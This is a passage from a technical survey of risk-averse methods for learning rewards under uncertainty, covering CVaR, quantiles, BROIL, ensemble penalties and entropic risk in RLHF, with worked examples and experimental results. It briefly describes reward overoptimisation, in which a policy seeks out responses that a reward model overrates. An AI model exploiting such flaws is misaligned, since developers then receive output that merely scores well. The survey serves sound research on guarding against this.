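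The pessimistic agent considers all the weights in a region around θ̂, large enough to contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, and maximises its worst-case return over that region. Because the region is an ellipsoid, the worst case has a simple form, known as a lower confidence bound:

θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · ‖φ_π − v‖.

Here φ_π is the average of the features of the policy's responses, v is a reference point and f is the size of the region. The norm ‖·‖ is large for combinations of features that the raters' comparisons seldom tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's shortfall against the best policy π* is at most

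K · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · ‖φ_π* − v‖,

where K depends on how widely the rewards can range. (If the comparisons leave some combination of features untested, the bound has a small extra term.) The coverage condition is that the last factor stays bounded, so the comparisons must tell the agent enough about the features of the best policy. They need not cover bad policies.

The reason is visible if the shortfall is split into three parts. Let J be the true return and L the worst-case return, both measured from the reference point, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises L. Then

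J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second part cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises L. The third cannot be positive either if the true weights are in the region, because L is then a lower bound on the true return. This leaves only the first part, the uncertainty about the best policy. A greedy agent has no such protection against overestimating the return of the policy it chooses.

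In the example, no rater saw Z, but the data still cover it because Z differs from Y in exactly the way W differs from X. The pessimistic policy's shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it did in a simulation of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same degree of coverage.

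Their result doesn't refute the case for maximising expected utility. A Bayesian agent whose prior treated X and Y alike would also act on the single comparison between them, and Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that this would be right on average over its prior. Zhu and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for each reward function separately, including those for which that comparison is misleading. Their proof requires fixed features and a linear reward. For nonlinear rewards, their bound on the estimation error has a term that more data does not remove. Developers of neural reward models have to use approximations, such as taking the lowest score in an ensemble.

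### Far-fetched reward functions

A maximin agent ignores how probable each function is, so a single far-fetched one can decide what it does. If r4 had a probability of one in a million instead of a quarter, the agent would still give A only one time in six and collect 10/3, although A would almost certainly score 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Syed and Schapire describe a more general case. If the apprentice does not know whether each feature is good or bad, it must add the negative of every feature to its list. Any departure from the expert then counts as a loss under some reward function, so v* is zero and the apprentice can only copy the expert, including the collisions if the expert is the bad driver.

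Defenders of maximin can reply that the set should contain only plausible functions, and that a designer can trim it. Huang and colleagues do this by lowering ε, and Zhu and colleagues do it by raising δ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trim the set without a threshold, because a function with a probability of one in a million will rarely appear among a modest number of samples. The exact threshold matters little in Zhu and colleagues' formula. With 100 features, reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the region by only about 2%.

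With a few sharply different functions, the threshold can matter a lot. Suppose a designer discards every function with a probability below 5%. If the probability of r4 falls from 5.1% to 4.9%, the agent goes from giving A one time in six to always giving A, and its return under r4 drops from 10/3 to −10. An agent that maximises the average also switches abruptly, from B to A, when the probability of r4 falls below a third. But A and B have the same mean at that point, so a small error in the probability barely lowers its mean return. Trimming also can't help if the set never contained the true function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

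## The case for trading average return against the tail

An agent that maximises its average return may accept a large risk of doing harm, but if it guards against the worst case instead, a single far-fetched reward function may determine what it does. A compromise is to use the probabilities in the reward posterior but give extra weight to the reward functions under which the chosen policy does badly. The designer must then decide how much extra weight to give them and how much of the bad tail to include.

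### Guaranteeing a return with a set probability

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied agents whose designers have only estimates of the rewards or of the effects of actions. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions.) According to Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, they found that planning for the worst case usually gives conservative policies. They proposed maximising a lower quantile of the return instead. The agent looks for the policy that allows the largest number y for which

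P( return(π, r) ≥ y ) ≥ α.

With α = 0.95, the policy's return has a 95% chance of being at least y, provided that the posterior is right. The guarantee doesn't limit how low the return can be in the other 5% of cases. In the example with three responses and four reward functions, an agent that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has a quantile of 2 + 8p at α = 0.75, so it always gives A, however much harm A does under r4. At any higher α, the quantile is the lowest return, and the agent gives A one time in six.

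Optimising a quantile is NP-hard in general because the agent has to choose which reward functions to ignore. With 100 equally likely functions and α = 0.95, it may ignore any five, and there are about 75 million ways to pick them. Once the five are fixed, finding the best policy for the worst of the remaining 95 is a simple linear program. Improving a policy in small steps may not find the best one, because the quantile can have several separate peaks. Response A and the earlier response D are two such peaks at α = 0.75, since an even mixture of them has a lower quantile than either alone. An agent that starts near D and makes small improvements will never reach A, and in a larger problem the peak it misses may be higher.

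The search disappears if the posterior over rewards is normal. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, u · r, so it is normal too. If the rewards have mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the return has mean u · r̄ and variance uᵀΣu. Both risk measures then take the form

u · r̄ − c · √(uᵀΣu).

For the quantile, c is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.64 at α = 0.95. For CVaR, c is the standard normal density at that point divided by (1 − α), or about 2.06. When c is positive, any local maximum of this expression is also its global maximum, and standard software can find it by solving a second-order cone program. Nguyen and colleagues credit Delage and Mannor with this result for the quantile. They add that the problem becomes intractable when the rewards are known and the transition probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a common choice for modelling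 unknown probabilities.

The covariance between the errors in the scores matters as much as their separate variances. Suppose a vacuuming robot's route crosses two unfamiliar rugs once each, and each rug's score has a standard deviation of 3. If the two errors are always equal, the route's return has a standard deviation of 6. If they are independent, it is about 4.2, and if they are always equal and opposite, it is 0.

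Under a normal posterior, CVaR at 95% equals the quantile at about 98%, so the choice between them matters little. But posteriors with a rare catastrophe are far from normal. For example, Response A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 8.7, so the normal formula gives a CVaR of −6 at α = 0.75, while the true value is −10. Nguyen and colleagues show that a designer who knows the mean and covariance but not the shape of the distribution can keep the same formula with a larger multiplier. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution, c = 4.4 is enough to guarantee the quantile at α = 0.95.

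### Blending the mean with CVaR

Brown and colleagues proposed a method that works for any posterior from which a designer can draw samples. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL) chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, r)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, r)],

where ψ is a measure of performance, in the simplest case the return. At λ = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. Brown and colleagues include the mean because attending only to improbable events can produce absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

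The blend also avoids the main objection to maximin. Maximising CVaR is equivalent to facing an opponent who can reweight the posterior but cannot multiply any reward function's probability by more than 1 / (1 − α). At α = 0.95 the limit is 20, so a reward function with a probability of one in a million can receive a weight of at most 20 in a million. A remains better than B as long as the weight on r4 is below a third. Even an agent with λ = 0 will therefore always give A if the posterior probability of r4 is below one in 60, whereas a maximin agent would give A only one time in six.

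Let p be the probability that a policy gives A. With the original probabilities and α = 0.5, if p is above 1/6, the worst half of the posterior consists of r4 and an equal weight of the other functions. For these policies, the mean return is 3 + 2p and the CVaR is 4 − 4p. Below 1/6, both rise with p.

| Probability of A (otherwise B) | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Blend at λ = 0.5 | Blend at λ = 0.8 |
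|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1/6 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

Raising p above 1/6 changes the blend at a rate of 2λ − 4(1 − λ) = 6λ − 4, which is positive only if λ is above 2/3. The mixture of one sixth A and five sixths B is therefore best until λ passes 2/3, after which always giving A is best. Including C in the mixture never helps. For a policy that gives A often, r4 has a weight of λ/4 + (1 − λ)/2 in the blend, which falls below a third once λ passes 2/3. With α = 0.75, r4 makes up the whole tail and the threshold rises to 8/9. If α is below 0.25, the tail is so broad that A is best at every λ.

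The policies between these two form the efficient frontier, on which an agent can raise its mean return only by lowering its CVaR. Here the frontier is a straight line, and each extra point of mean return lowers CVaR by 2 points. Maximising the blend selects one end of the line or the other, except at λ = 2/3, where every policy on the line ties. A designer who wants a policy in the middle can instead set a floor on CVaR. With a floor of 2, the agent maximises its mean return by giving A half the time.

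If the posterior is normal, the blend equals u · r̄ − (1 − λ) · c · √(uᵀΣu), so α and λ affect it only through the multiplier (1 − λ) · c. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.2, this multiplier is 1.65, so the blend gives almost the same policy as the 95% quantile.

### The linear program and its two versions

With Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, nobody has to specify in advance which functions belong to the tail. Brown and colleagues combine it with LPAL's method of planning over visit frequencies u(s, a). For N sampled reward functions r_i with probabilities p_i, they maximise

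λ · Σ p_i ψ_i + (1 − λ) · [ σ − Σ p_i z_i / (1 − α) ]

over the frequencies u, the number σ and one number z_i for each function. As in LPAL, the frequencies must be ones that some policy could produce. Each z_i must be at least σ − ψ_i and at least zero.

Here ψ_i is the policy's performance under r_i, which is linear in u. The objective penalises each z_i, so the solver makes it as small as the constraints allow, which is the shortfall below σ for functions in the tail and zero for the rest. Solving the program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues compare this with two hours for an earlier method on a similar grid, but that method solved a different problem, optimising CVaR over chance events under a known reward.

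In the absolute version of BROIL, ψ is the return. In the baseline-regret version, it is the return minus the demonstrator's return under the same function. The demonstrator's average return is a constant, so both versions give the same policy at λ = 1. A function is in the tail of the absolute version if the agent does poorly under it, even if nobody could do well, but in the tail of the baseline version if the agent does worse than the demonstrator. Subtracting the demonstrator's return also removes the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined, which must be fixed by convention in the absolute version.

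If the demonstrator in the example always gives B, response A is better by 8 under r1, r2 and r3 and worse by 16 under r4. With α = 0.5 the threshold is still λ = 2/3, but below it the agent now always gives B. The baseline version doesn't mix in any of A because B, by definition, never falls short of itself. (Comparing the agent with the best policy for each function, instead of with a demonstrator, gives another kind of regret.)

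### Machines and red cells

Brown and colleagues first tested the absolute version on machine replacement, a standard problem. A machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but its cost distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions, without demonstrations, and set α = 0.99, so 20 functions made up the tail.

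At λ = 1 the agent never replaced anything. At lower values of λ it sometimes replaced parts, and at λ = 0 it did so with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth. A small loss of average return produced a large improvement in CVaR. This shows that the trade can be favourable when costs have long tails. It does not show that the agent would do better in a real factory, since the policies were scored under the same assumed distributions they had been optimised for. Randomised maintenance may also be hard to implement. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, note that randomised policies are unworkable in some areas of medicine and difficult to evaluate after deployment.

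The second experiment used one ambiguous demonstration. The agent moved on a grid of white and red cells with unknown rewards, towards an exit in the bottom right corner. The demonstrator walked to the exit over white cells only, which gave the agent some evidence that red was worse than white but little evidence of how much worse. The agent had no demonstration from the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α = 0.95.

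The risk-neutral agent took the short cut through red. With λ = 0, the baseline version avoided red because the demonstrator had never entered a red cell, so an agent that did would do worse than the demonstrator under any function that heavily penalized red. The absolute version at λ = 0 crossed one red cell at the far right. Some of the sampled functions also penalized white cells, and penalized red cells only slightly more, so a long detour through white was risky too. An agent that is cautious about its total return can therefore enter a red cell, even though this looks reckless to an observer who worries only about red.

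The absolute policy also differed from the demonstration in one state. The researchers had assumed that the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, and the difference disappeared when they assumed a more reliable one.

Both versions beat LPAL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's average features while keeping actions as random as possible. The maximum-entropy agent sometimes crossed red cells or moved away from the exit. LPAL avoided red cells but wandered, and did not always leave quickly. The baseline version had a better mean and a better CVaR than either LPAL or the maximum-entropy agent.

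The comparison with LPAL shows less than it appears to, because LPAL was designed for features that are known to be good. Brown and colleagues removed this assumption so that all the methods would start with the same knowledge. Without it, as Syed and Schapire had warned, a worst-case agent can do no better than match the demonstrator's feature totals. The experiment confirms that a posterior is valuable in that situation, but it didn't compare BROIL with LPAL on a task where the methods know which features are good.

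### Extending the blend to continuous tasks

The linear program needs a list of every state and the probabilities of moving between them, which are rarely available for a robot with continuous movements. Javed and colleagues turned the same objective into a policy gradient method, PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy and records what happens.
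2. It scores every recorded run under each of the N reward functions and averages the scores to estimate the returns v_1, …, v_N.
3. It finds the best σ by trying each of the v_i, since the CVaR formula is made of straight segments that meet at those points.
4. It adjusts the policy to make well-scoring actions more likely, with a weight of λ · p_i on reward function r_i, plus (1 − λ) · p_i / (1 − α) if v_i ≤ σ.

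Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training on the posterior mean reward. Other values of λ require more computation but no more runs of the policy, which usually use the most resources.

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a known distribution over rewards. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the reward was the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 0.2, so the left side of the track was best on average and the middle was safest. In a navigation task, crossing grey terrain had a 70% chance of earning 40 or 50, a 20% chance of earning nothing, a 5% chance of losing 40 and a 5% chance of losing 500, for an average of 5. In a third task, entering a red region gave a robot arm an 80% chance of a bonus of 2 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 2. The agents became more cautious in all three tasks as λ fell. In the navigation task, the agent went straight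 through the grey terrain at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and took a longer path almost entirely outside it at low λ.

At λ = 0, however, the navigating agent had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than at λ = 0.2. The objective at λ = 0 is CVaR alone, so training had failed to find the best policy. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is how abruptly reward functions enter and leave the tail, although they got similar results with a smooth measure of risk. Another possible cause is that step 4 gives a function at the edge of the tail its full weight, when only part of that weight may belong there. In the example with α = 0.5, suppose the agent splits its time equally between A and B. Its returns are 6, 6, 6 and −2, and σ is 6. All four functions satisfy v_i ≤ σ, so the rule treats the entire posterior as the tail and pushes the agent towards A, which lowers its CVaR. Exact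 ties should be rare with many varied reward functions, and the error shrinks as each function's share of the tail gets smaller.

In the remaining experiments, the agent inferred its rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. TrashBot saw three comparisons, then had to pick up rubbish in a white area while staying out of the grey area around it. A robot arm saw five comparisons, then had to reach a target. In those demonstrations the arm never entered an uncertain region that now sometimes lay in its way. Each TrashBot run lasted 100 steps, and each arm run lasted 200.

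| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey area | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Imitation against a classifier (GAIL) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Risk-averse version of GAIL (RAIL) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
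| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

In the Atari game Boxing, with three comparisons, PG-BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it received, while the other methods' scores ranged from −15.0 to 1.7. The best-fitting and mean rewards put heavy weight on hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit.

The agent trained on the posterior mean is the most informative comparison, because it used the same posterior as PG-BROIL and differed only in its objective. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that no policy beats the mean-reward policy on average over the posterior, so PG-BROIL's advantage must come from imperfect training or from a true reward that differed from the posterior's average. The second explanation fits TrashBot well. Being in the white area happened to correlate with better demonstrations, so the mean reward for being there was about as high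 as for picking up rubbish, and the agent had little reason to work. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white area, so an idle agent did badly under them. PG-BROIL's caution helped because it gave more weight to these functions in the tail, which corrected the mean's error about the white area.

The figures probably overstate what a designer could expect in practice. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported the best λ they tried, which they could identify only because they knew the real goal. The arm's results at the target also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 60 for PG-BROIL and 70 for the mean reward, so the difference between 102.0 and 94.5 means little. The reduction in time spent in the uncertain region is larger, but it is an improvement only if that region is harmful.

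### Doubts about the posterior

BROIL takes the reward posterior as given. Later researchers have tried to guard against errors in the distribution itself, by considering every distribution within some distance of an estimated one (an ambiguity set). Xia (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures the distance by KL divergence and tests the resulting quantile guarantees on machine replacement. Ruan and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They blend the worst mean in the set with the worst lower quantile. In the notation used here, their objective is

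u · r̄ − λ · θ · ‖u‖ − (1 − λ) · c′ · √(uᵀΣu),

where θ is the size of the set. The first penalty discourages the agent from relying on a few states and actions. For a single prompt, ‖u‖ is 1 if the agent always gives the same response and 0.58 if it spreads its probability evenly over three. In the second penalty, c′ is the multiplier for a quantile with a higher α. Ruan and colleagues prove that doubt about the distribution is equivalent, for this quantile, to being more cautious under the original one. The proof assumes that the distribution at the centre of the set belongs to a family of symmetric shapes that includes the normal.

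Ruan and colleagues prefer the quantile to CVaR because it is easier to estimate. In their demonstration, a decision-maker had 1,000 samples of each of two actions and had to identify the one with the better worst 10%. As the fat tails of the reward distributions got fatter, the decision-maker was right much more often when using the quantile than when using CVaR. They also report that their method beat BROIL on both the mean and the quantile at three levels of risk, though the quantile comparison favours their method because BROIL doesn't optimise the quantile. A quantile is easier to estimate partly because it leaves out the extreme results, which an agent wary of catastrophe most needs to know about.

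*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies CVaR to the total reward an agent actually collects. The agent starts with a prior over entire environments, updates its beliefs as it acts, and maximises this CVaR. Its objective therefore covers both uncertainty about the environment and chance outcomes within it, whereas BROIL averages over chance outcomes before it measures risk. The mixture of one sixth A and five sixths B has an expected return of 3.33 under every function, so it carries no risk under BROIL's measure. But the agent still has a 1 in 24 chance of giving A when r4 is right and scoring −10. If CVaR at α = 0.5 also covers the random choice between A and B, the mixture has a CVaR of 1 and response C has a CVaR of 3, so the agent would choose C. This version suits a designer who would object to a single harmful answer even if the average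 across many conversations were good.

### Who chooses alpha and lambda

Brown and colleagues leave the choice of α and λ to the user's tolerance for risk and give α = 0.9 and above as typical for risky applications. The values Javed and colleagues used gave the tail very different weights. In TrashBot, with α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, a reward function in the tail counted 6 times as much, relative to its probability, as one outside it. The ratio was 24 in Boxing, with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, and 58 for the robot arm, with the same α and λ = 0.15. The method does not determine which settings are right for a new task. A designer can draw the frontier to see how much expected return each extra unit of CVaR gives up, but must still decide whether that loss is acceptable, perhaps on behalf of people who would bear the harm and would choose differently.

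The people who supply the preferences also have attitudes to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that CVaR methods make the robot's planning risk-averse without modelling risk aversion in the human choices it learned from. Suppose people compare driving styles that might lead to a crash, and a designer fits a reward function assuming they maximise expected utility. If they in fact give extra weight to the worst outcomes, the fitted reward will make crashes look worse than they consider them. An agent that then applies CVaR to this reward may count some of their caution twice. The paper proposes modelling the choices with cumulative prospect theory, a description of human decisions in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. This could separate people's caution from their goals. But their attitude to accidents may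 differ from how cautious they would want an agent to be about having misunderstood them.

The effect of these settings also depends on the scale of the reward functions. If r4 is scaled down by a factor of ten, the agent gives A at every value of λ when α = 0.5. Brown and colleagues fix the scale by giving the feature-weight vector of every sampled function the same length. This convention is reasonable, but it partly determines which functions end up in the tail.

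Finally, the method can guard only against reward functions that appear among the samples. If none of the samples is like r4, A looks both safe and good, and the agent will choose A regardless of the designer's choice of α and λ. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty in the agent's posterior.

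## The case for penalising each response by its uncertainty

BROIL and PG-BROIL both have to evaluate a whole policy under every sampled reward function. Developers of language models usually take the simpler approach of lowering each response's reward according to how uncertain that reward is, then passing the adjusted reward to an ordinary best-of-n sampler or reinforcement-learning algorithm. They do this because a search for high scores will find responses that the reward model overrates, and many of these will be unlike anything in the comparison data. If the reward estimates for such responses are also more uncertain, a penalty reduces the incentive to produce them.

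### Lowering the reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, score each response by the mean of an ensemble of reward models, by its minimum, or by its mean minus k times its variance. They do not consider the mean cautious, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the mean enough for a policy to exploit. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. Other developers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, σ. In the example with three responses and four reward functions, the rules give these scores:

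| Adjusted reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum | −10 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean − k · σ², with k = 0.1 | −2.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Mean − k · σ, with k = 1 | −3.7 | 1.3 | 3 |

The two values of k are not comparable. If k multiplies the variance, a developer who doubles every reward must halve k to keep the same choices, because the variance quadruples while the mean only doubles. If k multiplies the standard deviation, it can stay the same. Under a normal posterior, the adjusted reward is then a lower quantile, and with k = 1.64 the true reward has a 95% probability of exceeding it.

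Both penalties count scores above the mean as heavily as scores below it, so both fail the first requirement of coherence. If four members of an ensemble score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 21, the mean is 5 and the variance is 64. With k = 0.1, the variance penalty reduces the reward to −1.4, which is lower than the reward for a response that all five members score 0.

Like maximin, all these rules except the mean depend on each reward model's zero point. Adding 20 to every score under r4 gives A a score of 10 under every model, while B and C have variances of 108 and 75. The developer can avoid this dependence by shifting each model's scores to average zero over a fixed set of responses.

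*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) obtains a spread of scores from a single model. The training data contain ratings of each response on attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model learns to predict several evenly spaced quantiles of each rating. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as much as an equally large underestimate, so the best prediction has 10% of the ratings below it. A second network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each attribute.

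A developer could use the 10% quantile as the reward. Dorka's rule instead averages −exp(−c · r) over all the quantiles, which emphasises the low ones, and a larger c means more caution. However, the spread of the quantiles reflects noise and disagreement in the ratings, not epistemic uncertainty, so the rule penalises responses that divide people. Some developers will want that, but it is a different aim from guarding against ignorance of the reward.

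### A variance from adapter weights

Ensembles multiply the cost of training and running a reward model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, instead estimate epistemic uncertainty from one model trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small adapter, which adds to a weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. The uncertainty of each response comes from the adapter weights θ, through a Laplace approximation:

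1. The developer trains the adapter on comparisons in the usual way, with a normal prior of variance 1/τ on each weight. This gives the most probable weights, θ̂.
2. A quadratic approximation to the log posterior around θ̂ turns the posterior into a normal distribution with covariance Σ = (H + τI)⁻¹. The matrix H measures how sharply the fit to the comparisons worsens as the weights move away from θ̂.
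3. The gradient g(y) measures how much the reward of response y changes with each weight. For small changes, r(y) ≈ r̂(y) + g(y) · (θ − θ̂), where r̂(y) is the reward at θ̂.
4. Since θ is normal, so is the reward. Its mean is r̂(y) and its variance is g(y)ᵀ Σ g(y).

Suppose the adapter has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison whose outcome has probability p adds to H p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two responses' gradients. An evenly matched comparison between responses whose gradients differ by 1 in the first weight therefore adds 1/4, so 400 of them add 100 and reduce that weight's variance to about 0.01. If no comparison has tested the second weight, its variance stays at 1. A response with a gradient of 3 in the first weight alone then has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 3 for a response with the same gradient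 in the second weight alone.

The method treats the frozen weights as certain and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution around a single peak. Yang and colleagues also apply it to each member of an ensemble, and calculate the variance of the ensemble's mean by adding the n members' variances and dividing by n². This assumes that the members' errors are independent, although they are all trained on the same comparisons. It also ignores how much their best estimates differ. Five members with a variance of 9 each have a combined variance of 1.8, however far apart their scores are.

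### A formula for the size of the penalty

None of these methods determines k. Hahami and colleagues derive a value by imagining an opponent who can replace the reward distribution p of a response with another distribution, Q. The opponent wants the expected reward to be low but must pay for moving away from p. The response's effective reward is

r̃(y) = min over Q of { E_Q[r(y)] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

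To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r(y) / β)], and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by exp(−r(y) / β) and divides by Z. Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q* and rearranging gives

E_Q[r(y)] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z.

The right-hand side is smallest when Q = Q*, so

r̃(y) = −β · log E_p[exp(−r(y) / β)].

This is called the entropic risk measure. It equals the certain reward that an agent with the utility function −exp(−r / β) would find as good as the uncertain one, so it ranks single responses in the same order as Dorka's rule with c = 1/β. For response A at β = 2, the opponent puts 99.99% of the weight on r4, which lowers the expected reward almost to −10. The penalty for moving that much weight adds about 2.8, so A's effective reward is about −7.2.

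The older rules are limits or approximations of this formula. As β grows, the opponent can afford less and less, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can move all the weight to the worst function at almost no cost, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. Between these limits it can be expanded in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = mean − variance / (2β) + third central moment / (6β²) − …

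For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The variance penalty is then exact, with k = 1/(2β). For other distributions it leaves something out:

| β | k = 1/(2β) | A: exact | A: variance formula | B: exact | B: variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −9.3 | −70 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −7.2 | −13.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

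At β = 2 the variance formula gives A a score of −13.75, but no reward function scores it below −10, so no choice of Q could justify a score that low. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten, where two members flag a response that the other eight rate highly. At β = 10 the formula scores A too high because it ignores the long lower tail. Including the next term of the expansion can increase the error. At β = 2 it lowers A's score from −13.75 to −45. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because these can't estimate the higher terms reliably.

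Setting k to 1/(2β) also assumes that the opponent's β equals the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues equate the two for simplicity but acknowledge that they play distinct roles. The KL coefficient depends on how closely the developer wants to follow the reference policy, and the opponent's β depends on how far the developer trusts the reward posterior, so a developer could have strong views about only one of them. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 when they trained policies with the variance penalty. With β = 0.01, the formula gives k = 50, which is a hundred times the weight of 0.5 that worked best for them in best-of-n sampling.

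### The optimistic mirror image

Changing two signs in the formula produces the optimistic effective reward, β · log E_p[exp(r(y) / β)]. Hahami and colleagues derive it by treating reinforcement learning as inference. Suppose rewards are shifted so that the highest possible reward is zero, and a response "succeeds" with probability exp(r / β). Conditioning the reference policy on success weights each response's probability by exp(r / β). When the reward is known, this gives the best policy under a KL penalty. When the reward is unknown, the probability of success is averaged over the posterior, and the weight becomes E_p[exp(r / β)].

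Uncertainty now raises the effective reward. At β = 2, A, B and C score 9.4, 3.9 and 3. The agent prefers B to C because B's true reward might be higher than its estimate.

The three objectives differ in how they average the factors exp(r / β) that the plausible reward functions assign to a response. The optimistic formula takes their arithmetic mean and the pessimistic formula their harmonic mean. Maximising expected utility leads to their geometric mean, exp(r̄ / β), because it averages the rewards before exponentiating. The other two formulas need additional assumptions. In effect, the opponent in the pessimistic formula gives the agent a utility function over reward that flattens out as reward rises, while the success event in the optimistic formula gives it one that gets steeper.

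### The chance of doing worse than the reference policy

A developer may mainly want to avoid making a model worse than it was before training. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, define risk as the probability that the new policy's true return is no higher than the reference policy's. They assume that each response's learned reward equals its true reward plus independent normal noise of known variance, and compare two ways of limiting how far a policy can move. One limits the sum of the squared changes in the responses' probabilities. The other weights each squared change by the variance of that response's reward. They prove that the variance-weighted limit never leads to a higher risk than the unweighted one, provided the developer sets it so that it doesn't allow a larger move.

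For a small step, the true gain is Σ v(y) · r(y), where v(y) is the change in the probability of response y. The chance of a loss depends only on the gain's mean divided by its standard deviation. With independent errors, this ratio is highest when

v(y) is proportional to (r̂(y) − c) / σ²(y),

where c is the average estimated reward, weighted by 1/σ², which makes the changes sum to zero. This rule divides the reward by its variance, whereas the usual penalty subtracts the variance. The 2024 version of the paper omits c from its formula for language models, so the result depends on the arbitrary additive constant in the rewards. A revised version restores it.

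Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, X, Y and Z, equally often, and a developer takes a small step in the direction given by each rule. The changes below are scaled relative to the largest one, and the risk is calculated assuming that the true rewards are normally distributed around the estimates.

| | X | Y | Z | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 100 | |
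| Change with the plain reward | 0 | −1 | +1 | 42% |
| Change after subtracting 0.1 × variance | +0.59 | +0.41 | −1 | 56% |
| Change after dividing by variance | +0.97 | −1 | +0.03 | 23% |

Subtracting the variance increases this risk, because lowering the probability of Z is as much a bet on its reward as raising it. If Z turns out to be excellent, a policy that has dropped it will do worse than the reference policy. Dividing by the variance barely changes Z's probability and moves probability from Y to X, both of which have rewards the developer knows fairly well. In Banerjee and Gopalan's simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible responses, the risk was 5–7% when dividing by the variance, 16–19% with the plain reward, and 20–33% when subtracting the variance with k = 1.

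The guarantee covers only steps small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. In another simulation with much larger steps, the variance-weighted update was riskier than the unweighted one in one problem out of 20. For language models, Banerjee and Gopalan use the reward divided by its estimated variance in ordinary training with a KL limit. This minimises risk only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. Dividing by an estimated variance is also unstable when a few reward models happen to agree closely. Response C, with a variance of zero, would have an infinite weight.

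Like the lower quantile, their definition of risk ignores the size of a loss. If the reference policy always gives C, switching to A has a 25% chance of making the model worse, no matter how badly A scores under r4.

### Errors that offset one another

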